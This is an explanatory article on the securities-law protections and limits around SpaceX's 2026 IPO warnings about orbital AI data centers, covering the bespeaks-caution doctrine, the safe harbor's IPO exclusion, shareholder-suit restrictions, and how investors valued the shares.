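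Suppose SpaceX gives up on orbital data centers in 2028, its shares fall, and a buyer sues over the filing's claim that computing in orbit could eventually cost less than on the ground. Because that claim is a forecast, the buyer has to show that it was misleading when SpaceX made it, not just that it turned out wrong. SpaceX would answer that it had warned buyers about the risks that came true. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a court can dismiss the case if the warnings were clear enough that no reasonable investor would have taken the forecast as a promise.

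A well-known example is Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus for its bonds expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay its debts. It also warned that the casino had no operating history and that no operator had run one of that size in the city. The casino could not keep up its payments, and bondholders sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them, but it also held that a vague, general warning is not enough because the warning has to address the particular forecast.

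SpaceX is in a similar position because it also described something nobody had done at that scale. Its cautionary statement lists the possible deployment of AI satellites "as early as 2028" among the forecasts it covers. A buyer who sued only because SpaceX missed that date would probably lose.

Public companies usually also have a stronger defense, because a 1995 law created a safe harbor for forecasts. It applies if the company gave meaningful warnings or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. But the U.S. Code excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering". SpaceX's cautionary statement therefore does not claim this protection, and the company must rely on the older doctrine. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls that doctrine an important defense when the safe harbor is unavailable. It advises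 companies to write warnings that would satisfy both the doctrine and the safe harbor.

The exclusion leaves ordinary investors with less information. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that it prevents "nearly all public disclosure of management projections" in IPOs. Private forecasts continue, and before the SpaceX sale, Goldman Sachs, one of the lead banks, privately projected that the company's revenue would grow from $18.7 billion in 2025 to $474 billion in 2030. Small investors had the prospectus, which gave engineering goals and risk factors.

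Since the IPO, SpaceX has been able to use the safe harbor for its quarterly reports and earnings calls. It can protect Musk's forecasts on a call by referring listeners to its written risk factors, so the warnings still have legal value after the sale.

Statements of belief follow slightly different rules. SpaceX wrote, for instance, that it believed it could succeed at "significantly more modest volumes" than 100 gigawatts a year. The Supreme Court dealt with such statements in its *Omnicare* decision of 2015, about a pharmacy company that had written that it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if:

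- it did not really hold the opinion;
- the statement contains a false fact; or
- it left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and the omission makes the statement misleading.

The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. In the same way, if SpaceX had calculated that ten gigawatts a year would lose money, writing "we believe" would not protect it. There is no public sign of such a calculation.

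Even a successful claim may be worth little. Section 11 limits damages to the price the buyer paid, capped at the offer price, minus what the shares were worth when the buyer sued or sold. On December 4 the shares traded at $131.29, so someone suing that day could claim at most $3.71 a share, even if they had paid $161. For all 639 million shares in the offering, that comes to about $2.4 billion. SpaceX could reduce the amount by proving that something other than a misstatement or omission in the filing caused the fall.

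Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. This was easy in June, when only those shares could trade, but it gets harder as earlier shareholders sell theirs. Buyers have at most three years to sue, or until about June 2029. By then, SpaceX may have launched only its first few AI satellites, and it may still be unclear whether the full system can make money.

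### Problems that already exist

A warning about the future does not excuse hiding something that has already happened. One federal judge compared such a warning to telling a hiker there might be a ditch ahead when the Grand Canyon is a foot away. In 2023 an appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Facebook partly on this ground. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, and the shareholders argued that it knew at the time that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court took up the case and then dropped it in 2024 without ruling on the question.

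Law firms have since recommended wording to reduce this danger, and SpaceX used a version of it. Its risk factors open with a statement that they reflect "beliefs and opinions" and that references to past events do not indicate whether a risk has occurred. Such a general disclaimer probably would not excuse a specific warning that misled people, because any company could then hide a known failure by adding one sentence.

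SpaceX did report some past problems. It acknowledged earlier delays to Starship, and ten days after the 12th flight it disclosed that the FAA had classified the flight as a mishap. But if a prototype radiator for the AI satellites had already failed in testing, SpaceX could not have relied on its warning that equipment might "malfunction or fail". Nothing public suggests that such a failure occurred.

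The same limit applies to claims about the past. SpaceX wrote that it had "already solved the hardest part" of building AI satellites. A court might treat this as an opinion or as sales talk too vague to mislead anyone. If it treated the claim as a statement of fact, warnings about the future would be a poor defense.

### What SpaceX could say while selling shares

US law also limits what a company can say around an offering, so that buyers rely on the prospectus rather than publicity. Before it publicly files a registration statement, a company may sound out large institutions but may not offer shares to the general public. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly to include publicity meant to stir up interest. It generally exempts statements a company made more than 30 days before filing, provided they did not mention the offering. Musk's remarks at Davos and in early February came more than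 three months before the May 20 filing.

After filing, executives may promote the shares in live meetings. Written offers must be either a prospectus or a "free writing prospectus", extra sales material that must not conflict with the registration statement. Companies usually have to file this material with the SEC. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), for example, contains the documents for a sale to small investors in Britain. According to the announcement, they should buy only on the basis of the preliminary prospectus and a summary by Marex, the firm running the British sale.

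A recording that people can replay generally counts as a written communication. Musk's video of June 8 could still have been legal, because a company may publish a recorded investor presentation during the quiet period. The rules for this period restrict a company's unplanned remarks more than its organized sales campaign.

Breaking these rules may give buyers a year to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what the founders had said. The SEC relaxed the rules the following year.

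Section 11 covers only the registration statement. An investor suing over Musk's interviews would normally have to rely on the general ban on securities fraud and prove that Musk knew his statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true, not just that he was optimistic.

### Where shareholders can sue

SpaceX has made it harder for shareholders to sue. Its bylaws send shareholders' disputes, including claims under federal securities law, to the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024. If a court makes a final decision not to send a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitrators. If a court then refuses to order arbitration, the case goes to a federal court in Houston. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position.

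The ban on class actions probably matters most. An investor with 100 shares could have claimed at most $371 on December 4, far less than a lawyer would cost. A class action can combine millions of such claims to pay for one case. Without class actions, only investors with very large holdings have much reason to sue.

The bylaws also limit suits brought on the company's behalf against its own directors. To bring one, shareholders must together hold at least 3% of the company, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price.

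SpaceX warned investors that the law on these provisions is unsettled. The SEC had announced in September 2025 that an arbitration clause would not stop a company from going public. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers said that somebody will certainly challenge the arrangement and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

No shareholder appears to have sued over the orbital warnings by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the filing was accurate, because the satellites are not yet due and the possible damages are small.

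### Whether risk factors tell investors anything

Researchers have tested the charge of boilerplate by comparing the text of filings with share prices. Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg (2010) used software to measure how much of the wording in more than 2,000 American IPO prospectuses from 1996 to 2005 resembled other companies' prospectuses. Offer prices tended to be closer to the prices at which the shares then traded when a prospectus had more wording of its own and less standard wording. Their measure covered other parts of the prospectus as well as the risk factors.

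John Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied only the risk factors in annual reports from 2005 to 2008. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they wrote most about the kinds they were most exposed to. Share prices also swung more after longer disclosures, so investors seem to have taken them into account.

But when Yang Bao and Anindya Datta (2014) sorted the risks in annual reports into 30 types, they found that about two-thirds of the types had no measurable effect on how risky investors considered the shares. Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues (2016) help explain the difference. They measured how often companies named particular people, places, organizations, dates and amounts, and found that the market reacted more strongly to more specific disclosures. By that standard, SpaceX's warning that Tesla and Intel could leave Terafab is more informative than its warning about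 the economy.

Companies still have a reason to keep the standard text. Richard Cazier and colleagues (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticize risk factors that were long and full of boilerplate. A careful lawyer would therefore include both standard and specific warnings, as SpaceX's prospectus does.

These studies report averages across many companies, mostly ones that were already public. They make it reasonable to read SpaceX's specific warnings closely, but they cannot show how much any one warning affected its share price.

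### How investors valued SpaceX

Before the sale, the activist investor SOC Investment Group warned of an inflated valuation and poor transparency, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the IPO, citing "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*. The sale went ahead on schedule, and buyers initially pushed the price far above $135.

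| Date (2026) | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| June 11, offer price | $135 | |
| June 12, first close | $161 | +19% |
| Peak, within about a week | $211 | +56% |
| Mid-July | About $124 | −8% |
| September 23 | $148.36 | +10% |
| October 28 | $145.23 | +8% |
| November 27, early | $127.44 | −6% |
| December 4, during trading | $131.29 | −3% |

The September price comes from Byerly's *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Trading Down 4.1%* (2026), and the next two come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). 金融界 reported the December price.

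At its IPO price of $135 a share, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion. Analysts at the research firm Morningstar put its fair value at $780 billion. In their most optimistic scenario, which they gave a 7% chance, Starship would be fully reusable and data centers in orbit would be commercially viable. The company would then be worth $1.97 trillion, 11% more than at the IPO price.

If Morningstar's $780 billion is an average weighted by probability, its other scenarios average about $690 billion. An investor who accepted those two values would need to think the best case about 84% likely to justify paying $135:

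(1,770 − 690) ÷ (1,970 − 690) ≈ 0.84

Other analysts made very different assumptions. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued SpaceX's launch, Starlink and AI businesses separately and arrived at a total of about $1.3 trillion. In July, 17 of the banks that had managed the sale published share-price targets between $190 and $800, with a median of $225. The managing banks had earned about $500 million from the offering, which gave them an interest in its success. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, thought the banks' analysts were largely copying one another.

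Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space* took the satellites seriously but still called the IPO "nuts". The technology newsletter argued that the satellites would suit AI agents, which can work through long tasks without a person waiting for each answer. It also expected local opposition to make data centers on the ground harder to build. To estimate revenue, it used the roughly $15 billion a year that SpaceX charges to rent out 300 megawatts at Colossus. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt satellite would earn about $5 million a year.

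This helps explain the optimism, because $5 million a year is a lot for a satellite carrying perhaps $3.5 million worth of chips. But that price was set during a shortage. Ten gigawatts in orbit would earn $500 billion a year at the same price, and that much new supply would probably lower it.

Stratechery listed six assumptions behind its favorable case. SpaceX would have to solve the engineering problems, get Starship working and obtain enough suitable chips. Demand for computing would have to grow enormously, AI agents would have to run on simpler hardware, and opponents of data centers on Earth would have to succeed. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of proving true, the chance of all six would be 26%. The first four closely match risks in SpaceX's filing.

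### What the share price cannot show

It is hard to tell from the share price whether investors believed the warnings. In simple terms:

value of SpaceX = value of everything else + (chance that orbit succeeds × value if it does)

If everything else was worth $1.3 trillion, the remaining $470 billion could represent a 10% chance of a business worth $4.7 trillion or a 50% chance of one worth $940 billion. An investor who assumed a 10% chance would be taking the warnings much more seriously than one who assumed 50%, but both would pay $135 a share.

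There is also no market price from before the warnings, because SpaceX published them three weeks before its shares began trading. The first price already reflected whatever investors thought of the warnings. That price was also unusual because only about 5% of the company's shares were available to the public, and many index funds had to buy some of them regardless of what their managers thought of data centers in orbit.

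Later share price movements are also hard to interpret. The FCC authorized the constellation on November 25, which removed one of the risks SpaceX had described. When markets reopened on November 27 after Thanksgiving, the shares rose 6%. But EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 6% as U.S. Trading Resumes After Thanksgiving* (2026) linked the rise to a broader recovery in AI stocks, and Nasdaq futures had climbed nearly 3% that morning. A week later the shares fell more than 5%. That day's news was that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had confirmed she was leading a committee on a possible merger with SpaceX and that the companies had not reached an agreement.

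An investor could have believed every warning and still bought the shares for Starlink, or dismissed them all and still thought $135 was too much to pay even if the satellites worked.
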